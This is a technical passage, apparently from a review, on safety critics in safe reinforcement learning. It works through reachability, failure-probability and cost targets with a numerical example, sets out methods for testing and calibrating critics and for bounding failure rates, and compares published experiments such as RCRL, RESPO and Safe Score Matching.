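| Joint method, $K = 1{,}000$ | 5.61 |

None of these policies violated the constraint, but a poorly chosen scale reduced the joint method's reward. It earned the most reward of any method at the largest scale and less than the simple mask at the smaller ones.

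The safety theorem also assumes that the critic gives a clearly unsafe score to every action that has any probability of leaving the safe set under some disturbance. An averaged backup doesn't ensure this. The action with a 10% chance of $+1$ and a 90% chance of $-1$ scores $-0.8$, which breaks the assumption. If the disturbance accounts for all the randomness, the average covers only one next state and this problem doesn't arise.

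Rao and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot's torso. For each task, they set $K$ as high as they could without causing violations or unstable training, which gave values between 200 and 1,200. Over 1,500 test episodes per task, the average cost never exceeded 0.03. The safety critic learned at twice the rate of the reward critic so that it could keep up with the changing policy.

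Because the critic evaluates the current policy, the region it classifies as safe changes during training. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while staying within position limits, and it earned reward for moving right. The region classified as safe first grew to the right, where the policy was learning to go, and only later expanded towards the full safe set. Early in training, such a critic may classify a state as unsafe merely because the policy hasn't yet learned to handle it.

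The same experiments included a least-restrictive filter whose critic evaluated the safest policy. The joint method earned more reward on 10 of the 11 tasks. The filter had lower costs on two tasks, higher on four and equal on five. The filter corrected a task policy that had learned without regard to safety, so these results don't show that evaluating the current policy is better. In Zhang and colleagues' car task, training the task policy without the filter cut its reward from 19.2 to 9.0, even with the same kind of critic. Much of the reward gap in Rao and colleagues' comparison could have the same cause.

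## Working one example under all three targets and testing a trained critic

A designer has to choose the target, the discount factor and the treatment of chance together. The best way to see how much these choices matter is to evaluate the same decision under different combinations of them.

### Three actions

A robot is in a safe state and can take one of three actions:

- **Action A** leads to a certain, absorbing failure in 30 steps.
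- **Action B** leads to a failure at the next step with probability 0.1. Otherwise the robot is safe forever.
- **Action C** leads to ten steps of mild violation, starting at the next step. After that the robot is safe forever.

The margin is $-1$ in every safe state, $+1$ in A's and B's failures, and $+0.1$ during C's violations. Each violating step has a cost of 1, however mild the violation. For the failure-probability and cost critics, the episode ends when A or B leads to failure but continues through C's violations. C's violations have a margin above zero, so they belong to the failure set, and C's true failure probability is 1.

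| Quantity | $\gamma$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | none | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Discounted failure probability | 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| Discounted failure probability | 0.99 | 0.740 | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| Discounted cost | 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 5.86 |
| Discounted cost | 0.99 | 0.740 | 0.099 | 9.47 |
| Discounted worst margin, averaged | 0.9 | −0.915 | −0.820 | −0.010 |
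| Discounted worst margin, averaged | 0.99 | 0.479 | −0.802 | 0.089 |
| Discounted worst margin, worst case | 0.9 | −0.915 | 0.800 | −0.010 |
| Discounted worst margin, worst case | 0.99 | 0.479 | 0.980 | 0.089 |

The arithmetic at $\gamma = 0.9$ goes as follows:

- **Failure probability:** A scores $0.9^{30}$, B scores $0.1 \times 0.9$, and C scores 0.9 because its first violation is one step away.
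- **Cost:** A and B score the same as before, because their episodes end at the first violating step. C scores $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{10}$.
- **Worst margin:** A scores $-1 + 2 \times 0.9^{30}$ and C scores $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1$. B's next state is worth $-0.8$ on average and $+1$ at worst, so B scores $-0.1 + 0.9 \times (-0.8)$ or $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 1$.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted failure probability is 0.09 for B and 0.04 for A, even though A always fails and B fails one time in ten. At $\gamma = 0.99$, B scores 0.099 and A scores 0.74. The two scores are equal when $\gamma^{29} = 0.1$, or $\gamma \approx 0.924$. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic allows both actions at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only B at $\gamma = 0.99$.

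The reachability critic with averaging does worse at $\gamma = 0.9$, where all three actions pass a threshold of zero. A's failure is too far in the future to change the result. The nine safe outcomes in ten outweigh B's failure. C's violation starts at the next step, but it is so shallow that the current safe margin cancels it. If the critic uses the worst case instead of averaging at the same discount factor, it vetoes only B, the action least likely to cause a violation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic vetoes A and C with averaging, and all three actions with the worst case.

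When every action fails the test, many systems take the one with the lowest score. The worst-case reachability critic at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives C the lowest score, while the cost critic scores C almost 100 times higher than B. Both critics are correct, but they disagree because reachability doesn't account for how long a violation lasts and this cost signal doesn't account for how mild it is. The cost ranking also depends on what happens after a failure. If the simulation kept running and added a cost to A and B for every later step, their scores would be 74 and 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and C would have the lowest cost of the three.

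### Running a test

Nobody can work out these numbers by hand for a trained robot, but simulated runs can estimate them. A test has four steps:

1. Choose states and actions like those the robot will meet, and keep them out of the training data.
2. From each state, take the chosen action and then follow the policy that the critic assumes.
3. Compute the critic's own target from the recorded run, with the same discount factor and the same treatment of failure.
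4. Compare the result with the critic's score.

In step 2, a critic of the safest policy needs rollouts of the escape policy, not of the task policy. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) test their reachability critics this way and take only one random state from each recorded run. States in the same run share an outcome, so 500 states from one failed run are closer to one piece of evidence than to 500.

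The training code is worth trying first on a toy problem with a known answer. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) checks critics on a grid of states for a particle that must stay between two walls. A critic trained with Srinivasan and colleagues' backup identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. The paper also notes that its reachability critic learned nothing useful outside the safe set, because episodes ended on failure and left no data there.

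### Failure-probability critics and calibration

For a discounted failure-probability critic, a rollout that fails at step $T$ counts as $\gamma^T$, and one that never fails counts as 0. The critic's score should match the average of these values. Every rollout of action A fails, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the average is 0.042, so 0.042 is the correct score. A designer who compared it with the raw failure rate of 100% would wrongly reject the critic.

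The raw failure rate is still worth recording, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = P(\text{failure}) \times \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T \mid \text{failure}].$$

Pan and colleagues use this split for success. It gives $1 \times 0.042$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.9$ for B. Reporting both factors shows whether a low score comes from a rare failure or a late one.

One rollout per state is too little to check the critic's score for that state, so testers usually pool states with similar scores. A critic is calibrated if its scores match the average outcomes, so actions it scores near 0.1, for example, should have an average outcome near 0.1. To compute the expected calibration error, testers sort the scores into bins, find the gap between the average score and the average outcome in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of scores in each bin.

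A critic can have a small calibration error and still be useless. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that a model that always outputs the overall average is perfectly calibrated. They therefore use the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, which penalises both poor calibration and a failure to tell cases apart. They also plot the score of a constant predictor for comparison, which is important when failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail, a critic that always outputs 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099, and one that always outputs 0 has a score of 0.0100. Both scores look excellent, even though neither critic can warn of a failure.

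When failures are rare, most scores also fall into the lowest bin. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, which helps. But for a veto, the scores near the threshold matter most, and they may need a separate bin. With 100 runs in that bin and a true failure rate of 10%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

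Recent studies find that uncalibrated predictors are often off, and that correcting them helps:

- *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicted the chance that image-controlled vehicles and a cart with a pole would stay safe. Its typical uncalibrated predictor was too extreme, with chances below one half too low and chances above one half too high. Recalibration consistently reduced the error, even for predictions far ahead.
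- Francis-Meretzki and colleagues predicted whether robots that follow written instructions would complete their tasks. Predictors trained by bootstrapping had better Brier scores than predictors trained directly on the final outcome, in every combination of robot model and benchmark they tried.
- *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* had a robot tilt a filled bottle 50 times and recorded the predicted chance of a spill just before each one. The learned model could express that a spill was possible, but its probabilities didn't match the true risk when the robot couldn't observe everything that mattered.

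A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before the final sigmoid. The designer fits the constant on held-out data. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* notes that this takes little computation and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It therefore can't fix a critic that ranks A below B.

A further problem with recalibrating a discounted score against raw failures is that the score mixes how likely a failure is with when it happens, and no function of the score alone can separate the two. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure in 23 steps scores 0.089, and action B scores 0.090. If the calibration data hold equal numbers of each, the correction maps both to a failure probability of about 55%. That is right on average but far from the true probabilities, which are 100% for the certain failure and 10% for action B.

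Some critics are miscalibrated on purpose. Ju and colleagues train several critics and combine their scores, giving extra weight to the most pessimistic ones. The combined score should be higher than the observed failure rate, and a test can measure by how much.

### Cost critics

A cost critic's score should match the average discounted cost of the rollouts. For action C at $\gamma = 0.99$, that average is 9.47, while a plain count of violating steps gives 10. The comparison has to use an average because single runs can differ widely from it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also estimates expected cost by averaging over separate evaluation runs.

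This average is hard to estimate when high-cost events are rare. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a violation with a cost of 100. Its expected cost is 1, but 100 rollouts have a 37% chance of containing no violation. The observed average is then 0, and a correct critic appears to overestimate the cost. If two violations occur, the observed average is 2, and the same critic appears to underestimate the cost by half.

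The direction of a critic's error matters more for costs than for rewards. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) argues that a reward critic can be wrong about the size of its values as long as it ranks actions correctly, but a cost critic that underestimates can lead to an unsafe policy. With a budget of 2.5, a critic that underestimates by 0.5 lets through actions with a true cost of 3. Squared error doesn't show this, because it treats underestimates and overestimates alike. A test should therefore also report the average signed error, especially for scores near the budget. The paper's remedy is to train several critics and add a multiple of their disagreement to their average score.

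### Reachability critics

Testing a reachability critic requires two comparisons. One checks whether the critic learned the discounted value. To compute that value, Tabbara and colleagues apply the discounted backup step by step from the end of a rollout to the beginning. For action A at $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives 0.479.

The second comparison ignores the discount and checks the critic's score against whether the rollout ever violated the constraint. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a perfectly trained critic scores A at $-0.915$. This score matches the discounted rollout exactly but classifies A as safe, even though A leads to a violation. If a critic fails only the second comparison, more training won't help, and the designer has to change the discount or the threshold.

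The sign test can go wrong in two ways. A false-safe result is a doomed state that the critic approves, and a false-unsafe result is a safe state that it rejects. Suppose a test covers 10,000 states, of which 100 are doomed, and the critic approves 20 of the doomed states and rejects 500 of the safe ones. Papers divide the false-safe count by different totals, which can change the reported rate a hundredfold. In this example, the rate is 20% if divided by the number of doomed states and 0.2% if divided by the number of all states tested.

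| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doomed states that the critic approves | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Share of approved states that are doomed | 20 / 9,420 | 0.2% |
| Share of safe states that the critic rejects | 500 / 9,900 | 5% |

Chen and colleagues report the measure in the top row. The measure in the middle row falls whenever the test includes more easy, safe states, even if the critic doesn't change.

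Error rates also don't measure how early the alarm comes. For each run that fails, the designer can record the number of steps between the first alarm and the failure. Dividing this by the longest possible warning gives the share that Chen and colleagues use. For action A, an exact critic at $\gamma = 0.99$ raises the alarm at once, with all 30 steps left. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it raises the alarm with 6 steps left, which is 20% of the longest possible warning.

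When outcomes are random, the same state can lead to failure in some rollouts and not in others. If the critic approves action B, one rollout in ten will still fail. The approval is an error only if the designer considers a 10% risk too high, so the designer has to set the acceptable risk before the test. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) object in *EigenSafe* that a reachability value, which isn't a probability, can be inconsistent or too cautious in noisy systems.

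### Setting the threshold from test data

Test results can also be used to adjust the threshold. Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that turns errors on held-out data into a bound on new errors. For each held-out state, they record how far the critic underestimated the danger, or zero if it didn't. If 95% of these errors are at most 0.2, they add 0.2 to every score, which has the same effect as lowering the veto threshold from 0 to $-0.2$.

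The bound then holds for at least 95% of new states on average over possible calibration sets, provided the new states resemble the calibration states. The true share varies from one calibration set to another, and their formula gives a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points with 100 calibration states and 0.7 with 1,000. The correction covers only errors relative to the discounted value, so it does not help with action A at $\gamma = 0.9$.

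*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* sets its threshold on the predicted failure probability according to the share of unsafe runs that may be approved. For a target of 12%, the threshold was 0.02 for a controller that used colour images and 0.24 for one that used several kinds of sensor data. With a filled bottle, both failed at close to the target rate. Although both models nominally output probabilities, a threshold copied from one to the other would have been wrong by a factor of 12.

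A threshold can also keep changing while the robot runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares the critic's value at each state with its value one step later and adjusts the threshold when the two are inconsistent. The method controls how often the robot takes actions that the critic rates as unsafe. This is weaker than controlling how often the robot fails, because the critic's values can be wrong even when they are consistent from step to step.

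### Late failures

Short test rollouts favour critics that underestimate risk. Suppose the designer tests action A with 25-step rollouts and none of them fails. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct score of 0.74 then looks like a large overestimate, and a critic that scores A at zero looks perfect.

Discounting limits the error from stopping a rollout early. If a rollout stops at step $H$ without a violation, later steps could have added at most $\gamma^{H+1}$. Keeping this below 0.01 takes 43 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 458 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4,602 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A cost critic needs longer rollouts because a late violation can keep adding cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 per step, it needs 916 steps.

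Tabbara and colleagues instead fill in the missing future with the critic's own value at the last state. This works if the horizon is long enough for discounting to make that value negligible, as they recommend for tasks without a fixed end. In a short test it is circular. For example, if the critic wrongly scores the state at step 25 of action A as $-1$, the rollout estimate is also $-1$, and the two agree perfectly.

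No rollout is long enough to measure an undiscounted failure probability directly. A robot with a 1% chance of falling at every step falls in 63% of 100-step runs and in 95% of 300-step runs, and eventually it always falls. Statisticians call runs that end before a failure right-censored. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which trains agents from a single failure signal, counts these runs as survivals and leaves a correction for censoring to later work. It is safest to report the horizon with the probability, for instance "a 5% chance of failure within 500 steps".

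Jang and colleagues add that in a noisy system the chance of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state, so it can't be used to tell which state is safer. They instead estimate how fast the chance of survival shrinks. After many steps, that chance is roughly a constant that depends on the starting state, multiplied by a fixed factor for each step, so the survival curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line past the end of the rollouts is reasonable when falls happen at random at a steady rate, but it fails for action A, whose survival curve is flat for 29 steps and then drops to zero.

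### Testing the veto as well as the critic

A safety system can increase failures even if its critic is good. Suppose 5% of runs fail without a veto. The critic catches 90% of these, and the recovery policy saves half of those, which reduces failures to 2.75%. But the critic also interrupts 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, and a quarter of those interruptions cause a failure. That adds 2.4 percentage points, bringing the total to about 5.1%, slightly more than without the veto.

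*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies critics of software agents built on language models and tests them by what happens after they raise an alarm. In one condition, the system undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, and in another, the agent only receives a warning.

Using the critic to choose actions also exposes errors that recorded data may not reveal. In a food-preparation task, Jang and colleagues had a robot arm generate 50 candidate actions at each step and take the one their critic ranked $k$-th safest. Higher-ranked actions generally led to safer runs, but the top-ranked action was an exception, and the tenth-ranked worked best. They attribute this to the critic's unreliable scores on unfamiliar actions. With 20 trials per setting, the exact best rank is uncertain, but picking the lowest of many noisy danger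 scores is a known problem.

A new threshold changes which states the robot visits, so the old test states may no longer be representative. Tabbara and colleagues therefore run a second test, on complete runs of the final system from new starting states. The test conditions matter too. Ju and colleagues trained their critic on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead gave the best results in that test, and looking 50 steps ahead tended to do worse.

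### What zero failures can prove

If a system fails in a share $p$ of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is 5%. After 3,000 clean runs, a designer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A fleet that makes 3,000 runs a day could still average about three failures a day.

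The general rule is that $n$ runs without a failure put the 95% upper limit at about $3/n$:

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to 0.16%. If the designer then fixes the cause, the count of runs restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The limit also applies only to runs with the same length and conditions as the test runs.

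The same calculation applies to a corrected threshold. If the designer adds the largest underestimate found in 3,000 independent test states to every score, Tabbara and colleagues' formula gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of new states have a larger underestimate. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a learned safe set, and the user chooses the confidence and the permitted share of unsafe states.

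Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more runs than bounding it. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so getting it down to about 10% takes 100 failures. At a true rate of 0.1%, that means 100,000 runs.

Provoking failures takes fewer runs than waiting for them. Chen and colleagues began each recorded episode with a random disturbance that drove the robot towards danger. This yields enough failures to measure missed alarms and warning times, but the failure rate in such a test isn't the rate in normal use. To convert one to the other, the designer has to know how often the disturbance occurs in normal use. If the robot falls after 2% of hard pushes and meets a hard push in one run out of 100, pushes cause falls in 0.02% of runs. A test of 3,000 runs that each include a hard push would produce about 60 falls, enough to measure the 2% fairly well,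 whereas 3,000 ordinary runs would most likely produce none or one. Falls with other causes have to be tested separately.

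## Experiments that compare the targets

Several papers have trained one policy with a reachability critic and another with a cost critic, with conflicting results on which is safer. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found fewer violations with the reachability target, while *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) found far more violations with it. Most of these experiments compare whole algorithms, so the policy, the failure signal and the method of enforcing the constraint change along with the target.

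### A graded margin against a count of violations

Yu and colleagues replace the usual budget on expected cost with a limit on the worst margin $V(s)$. The policy maximises reward subject to $V(s) \le 0$ in every starting state from which it can stay safe. Each state has its own constraint, so a network $\lambda(s)$ supplies a separate Lagrange multiplier for each one. Training adjusts the policy to lower the following quantity and the multiplier network to raise it:

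$$\mathbb{E}\left[-V_R(s) + \lambda(s)\,V(s)\right],$$

where $V_R$ is the expected reward. The multiplier rises where $V(s)$ is above zero and falls where it is below. In a doomed state no policy can bring $V(s)$ down to zero, so the multiplier climbs to its cap and the policy mostly tries to make the worst violation smaller.

In the main test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle of radius 1 while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The circle runs from altitude 0 to 2, so a drone that tracked it perfectly would be outside the permitted band for two thirds of each lap. Yu and colleagues built five methods on the same learning algorithm and ran each five times. Their reachability method, RAC, ended with no violations and followed the circle closely inside the band. A method that limited the discounted cost earned a higher return but kept violating the altitude limits, and so did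 one with a fixed penalty. Two methods with hand-designed safety functions tracked the circle poorly.

They also tested three navigation tasks with obstacles. The reachability method again had the fewest violations, and its return was similar to or better than that of the methods with hand-designed safety functions.

All the drone methods shared a code base and most of their settings, but three things changed along with the target:

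- **The failure signal.** RAC learned from a graded margin, the distance to the nearest altitude limit. The cost method learned from an indicator.
- **The multiplier.** RAC had one for each state, and the cost method had one for all states.
- **The multiplier's learning rate.** It started 500 times higher for the cost method.

The first difference matters because a cost critic can also use a graded signal. Mestres and colleagues trained theirs on a cost that rises before the robot reaches the boundary. The drone experiment doesn't show how a cost critic would have done with the same information as RAC. Yu and colleagues also don't list the budget they gave the cost method, so that budget may have allowed some of its violations.

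### RESPO and the opposite result

Ganai and colleagues call their method RESPO. It trains two safety critics, and neither predicts a worst margin. One is a cost critic, $V_C$. The other, which they call a reachability estimation function, has the backup

$$p(s) = \max\left(c,\; \gamma\,p(s')\right).$$

For values between 0 and 1, this is the discounted failure-probability backup. The policy then minimises

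$$(1-p)\left(-V_R + \lambda V_C\right) + p\,V_C.$$

At $p = 0$ this is the ordinary Lagrangian objective. As $p$ approaches 1, the reward drops out and the policy is trained only to reduce the total cost. Dividing the objective by $1-p$ gives cost a weight of $\lambda + p/(1-p)$ relative to reward, so the second critic adds 1 to the weight at $p = 0.5$ and 9 at $p = 0.9$.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with five seeds and runs of 9 million steps. RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safety-constrained methods. Where another constrained method earned more, it also had several times as many violations as RESPO.

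Two of the seven constrained baselines give more evidence about the choice of target. RCRL is Yu and colleagues' method, and FAC is a similar method that limits the discounted sum of costs. Ganai and colleagues built both on the same code, gave both a multiplier network and set both limits to zero, so the main remaining difference is the target.

| Task | RCRL, worst violation | FAC, summed cost |
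|---|---|---|
| Car driving to goals | low reward, low cost | low reward, low cost |
| Robot pressing buttons | high reward, over three times RESPO's cost | low reward, low cost |
| Drone flying in a circle | low reward, low cost | fairly high reward, low cost |
| Ball with a speed limit | high reward, high cost | low reward, low cost |
| Two-legged runner | high reward, very high cost | low reward, moderate cost |
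| Robot arm | high reward, very high cost | fair reward, moderate cost |

Ganai and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they replaced RESPO's cost critic with one that predicts the worst violation and left everything else unchanged, including the failure-probability critic. The reward stayed fairly high, but the cost became very large.

One reason is that the worst violation doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts. A drone that has strayed 0.3 metres outside its zone has a worst violation of 0.3 metres whether it returns at once or stays there forever, but its summed cost grows until it returns. Of the two targets, only the summed cost therefore gives the policy an incentive to return.

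Ganai and colleagues demonstrated this with a point mass that had to keep its position and speed within limits. They started it in a state where it hadn't yet broken a limit but couldn't avoid doing so. The RESPO policy overshot the limit and then returned to the safe set, while the RCRL policy never returned.

The failure signal also put the reachability target at a disadvantage. Costs in these experiments are zero in every safe state, so the critic can't distinguish a robot in the open from one about to hit a wall. Because the signal never goes below zero, the multiplier can only rise, whereas in Yu and colleagues' drone task it can fall because $V(s)$ is negative in safe states. FAC has the same problem, since a sum of costs is never negative either. On the Safety Gym tasks, FAC's average multiplier grew to as much as nine times RESPO's, and its reward was low.

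Yu and colleagues gave the cost critic a less informative signal than the reachability critic. Ganai and colleagues gave the reachability critic a signal that did not measure how far safe states were from a violation. Neither group trained critics for both targets on the same graded margin.

### Safe Score Matching

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) combines a reachability critic with a diffusion policy. The critic uses Fisac and colleagues' discounted backup and assumes that the safest actions will follow. To judge a state, the software draws one action from the policy, adds random variations to it and takes the lowest critic score among these candidates. If that score is at or below zero, training moves the policy towards actions with more reward, provided those actions also score at or below zero. Otherwise, training moves the policy towards actions with a lower worst margin.

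The experiments compared the method with four others on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a speed limit. CAL and ALGD both limit the expected cost to 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Method | Safety target | Policy | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah violating steps | Swimmer reward | Swimmer violating steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
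| Safe Score Matching | worst margin | diffusion | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| RAC | worst margin | Gaussian | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 |
| RESPO | failure probability and cost | Gaussian | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 |
| CAL | expected cost | Gaussian | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 |
| ALGD | expected cost | diffusion | 2,695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 |

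On HalfCheetah, Safe Score Matching has the fewest violations and RAC has the most. Both use a worst-margin critic, so the gap between them can't come from the target. RAC's average comes almost entirely from two of its five runs, in which the multiplier fell to about zero and the runner then broke the speed limit at nearly every step. Safe Score Matching has no multiplier, so it can't fail in this way.

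ALGD is the closest match to Safe Score Matching among the expected-cost methods because it also trains a diffusion policy, but it made two updates per step of experience and Safe Score Matching made one. CAL made ten updates per step, and RESPO trained on ten times as much experience as the others.

On HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues also assigned every violation a margin of 0.5, however slight. A larger margin for failure lengthens the warning. If the margin is $-0.1$ before a violation and stays at 0.01 once it begins, raising the 0.01 to 0.5 extends an exact critic's warning from 9 steps to 178 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount used in these runs. The paper doesn't report a HalfCheetah result without this change.

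Three further tasks involved a drone tracking a circle, a drone flying to a target in three dimensions and a simulated F-16 jet. Safe Score Matching scored best on the main performance measure in all three. The researchers also used each method's safety estimate to classify starting states as safe or unsafe, then ran that method's policy to check. CAL classified the largest number of unsafe states as safe on every task. On the circle task, though, RESPO classified more states as safe than Safe Score Matching did, and a larger share of them turned out to be safe.

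Even when the target is the same, details of the method can affect the results a lot. In the three-dimensional drone task, the standard version of Safe Score Matching compared 8 candidate actions and violated the constraint in 2.2% of 500 test episodes. With 32 candidates, it had no violations, but the drone's average final distance from its target state rose from 0.32 to 0.45. When a separate network estimated the lowest score instead, the average distance was 3.60.

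### How much the policy class matters

A Gaussian policy draws its actions from a bell curve centred on one action. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a curve wide enough to cover both routes also covers the obstacle. A diffusion policy can assign high probability to both routes and low probability to the middle.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in a task where a car drives to goals among hazards. They trained a diffusion policy (QSM-Lag) and a Gaussian policy (SAC-Lag) under the same limit on expected cost.

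| Method | Policy | Cost budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | Gaussian | 5 | 30.89 | 8.25 |
| QSM-Lag | diffusion | 5 | 36.25 | 1.58 |
| SAC-Lag | Gaussian | 0 | 29.01 | 5.67 |
| QSM-Lag | diffusion | 0 | 36.34 | 1.27 |
| Safe Score Matching | diffusion | none | 36.10 | 1.00 |

With a budget of zero, switching from the Gaussian to the diffusion policy cut the cost by 4.40. Switching from the diffusion policy to Safe Score Matching, which also changes the target, cut it by another 0.27. Comparing only SAC-Lag with Safe Score Matching would have made the whole reduction of 4.67 look like an effect of the new method, although 94% of it occurs without a reachability critic.

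The remaining 0.27 is too small to attribute to the target, because Safe Score Matching's cost on this task ranged from 0.52 to 1.05 when the researchers changed one of its coefficients at a time. The policy comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the policy either, because the two policies need different training rules. It also covers only one task, with a fixed layout of hazards.

Tuning can have effects of a similar size. Simsir and colleagues' baseline was a Gaussian method with a cost critic, and a higher learning rate for its policy reduced the return on one navigation task to about zero. They also had to prevent the cost critic from predicting negative values, because without that limit it predicted around $-800$ when the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. Almost any alternative would have looked good compared with a carelessly tuned version of this baseline.

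Ablations avoid many of these problems. Simsir and colleagues replaced their first-violation critic with a discounted cost critic, which did worse on violations. Ganai and colleagues replaced a cost critic with a worst-violation critic, and the cost critic did much better. These results are compatible because each study compared the cost critic with a different alternative. Simsir and colleagues' policy also still received feedback on its total cost through the multiplier, whichever critic it used. Chen and colleagues also changed only the training rule, but all their critics predicted the worst margin, so their results don't compare that target with cost.

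### How the score favours a target

Benchmarks usually report the average number of violating steps. A cost critic is trained to predict nearly the same quantity, but with a discount, while a reachability critic ignores how long violations last. Ganai and colleagues measured safety by summed cost, which favours the cost critic once violations have begun.

Other measures favour reachability. Li and colleagues classified a starting state as unsafe if it led to even one violating step. CAL's critic predicts expected cost, and CAL trains its policy to stay within a budget, so its training didn't require it to eliminate every violation. Its poor result is a good reason not to use CAL where any violation is unacceptable, but it doesn't show that CAL's critic predicts cost badly.

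The same objection applies to ranking methods by their number of violations. A method with a budget of 25 satisfies its constraint at 25, and one that stays at zero may have given up reward the budget would have allowed. On Swimmer, Safe Score Matching had the fewest violations, but ALGD earned slightly more reward and was also well within the budget. Which method did better depends on whether the designer wants zero violations or the most reward within the budget.

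How much reward a strict method gives up depends on the task. In Yu and colleagues' drone task, the agent is rewarded for tracking a circle that lies mostly outside the permitted band, so more violations bring more reward for most of the lap. On HalfCheetah, Safe Score Matching received a reward of about 2.75 per step. If speeding doubled that, speeding for all 25 steps the budget allows would add only about 69, or 2.5% of the total.

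It can also be hard to judge from a few seeds whether a method met its budget. CAL exceeded the budget by about 3 steps on both tasks, and ALGD exceeded it by 17 on HalfCheetah. With five seeds, the standard errors of these averages are about 6, 10 and 18 steps, so none of the three is clearly over the budget. Conversely, RAC's average of 14.5 on Swimmer is within the budget, but its standard deviation of 28.4 is possible only if at least one of the five runs exceeded 25.

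Giving every method a budget of zero can make training fail. When Ganai and colleagues did this with a standard Lagrangian method, its multiplier grew so large that the reward was close to zero. This didn't happen to QSM-Lag with a budget of zero, so the collapse isn't inherent in cost critics. It is fairer to train the cost method with several budgets and compare its reward with the reachability method's at the same number of violations.

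Results for the final policy also leave out violations during training. Yu and colleagues report that their method has more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set. The cost of Safe Score Matching peaked in the first tenth of training. Early violations may not matter for a policy trained in simulation, but they matter as much as later ones for a robot that learns while it is deployed.

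### Tasks that really have a budget

Yu and colleagues object to limits on average cost because a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment. Their argument is convincing for collisions, but not for battery use or gearbox wear, which can't be zero.

Some unsafe events are also hard to avoid completely. In Brahmanage and Kumar's shipping test, the method with the fewest close encounters completed no voyages, so a designer there has to decide how many encounters to accept.

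A reachability critic can handle a budget if the state includes the amount remaining. Yu and colleagues suggest using the negative of that amount as the margin. With a budget of 25, the margin is $-25$ at the start, $-5$ after 20 violations and $+15$ after 40. An episode stays within its budget exactly when its worst margin is at or below zero.

This constraint is stricter than the usual limit on expected cost. With a limit of 25 violations per episode, a policy that has none in half its episodes and 50 in the other half satisfies the usual limit, because its average is 25. The reachability constraint rejects that policy because half its episodes exceed the limit by 25. The stricter constraint suits a battery that has to last through every trip, while a limit on the average is suitable for a whole fleet's maintenance bill.

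Some tasks need both kinds of limit. Ganai and colleagues simulated two drones that had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. The drones had to avoid the walls and stay more than 0.5 metres apart, and they were supposed to stay within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. RESPO used a separate failure-probability critic and a cost limit of zero for each of the first two constraints, and an ordinary cost budget for the third. The wall constraint took priority over everything else. In the published trajectories, the RESPO drones reached their goals without touching a wall, but they briefly came too close to each other and later lost contact while one waited for the other. The drones trained with the three comparison methods all hit a wall. Those methods could not rank the constraints, so the result is stronger evidence for setting priorities than for any one prediction target.
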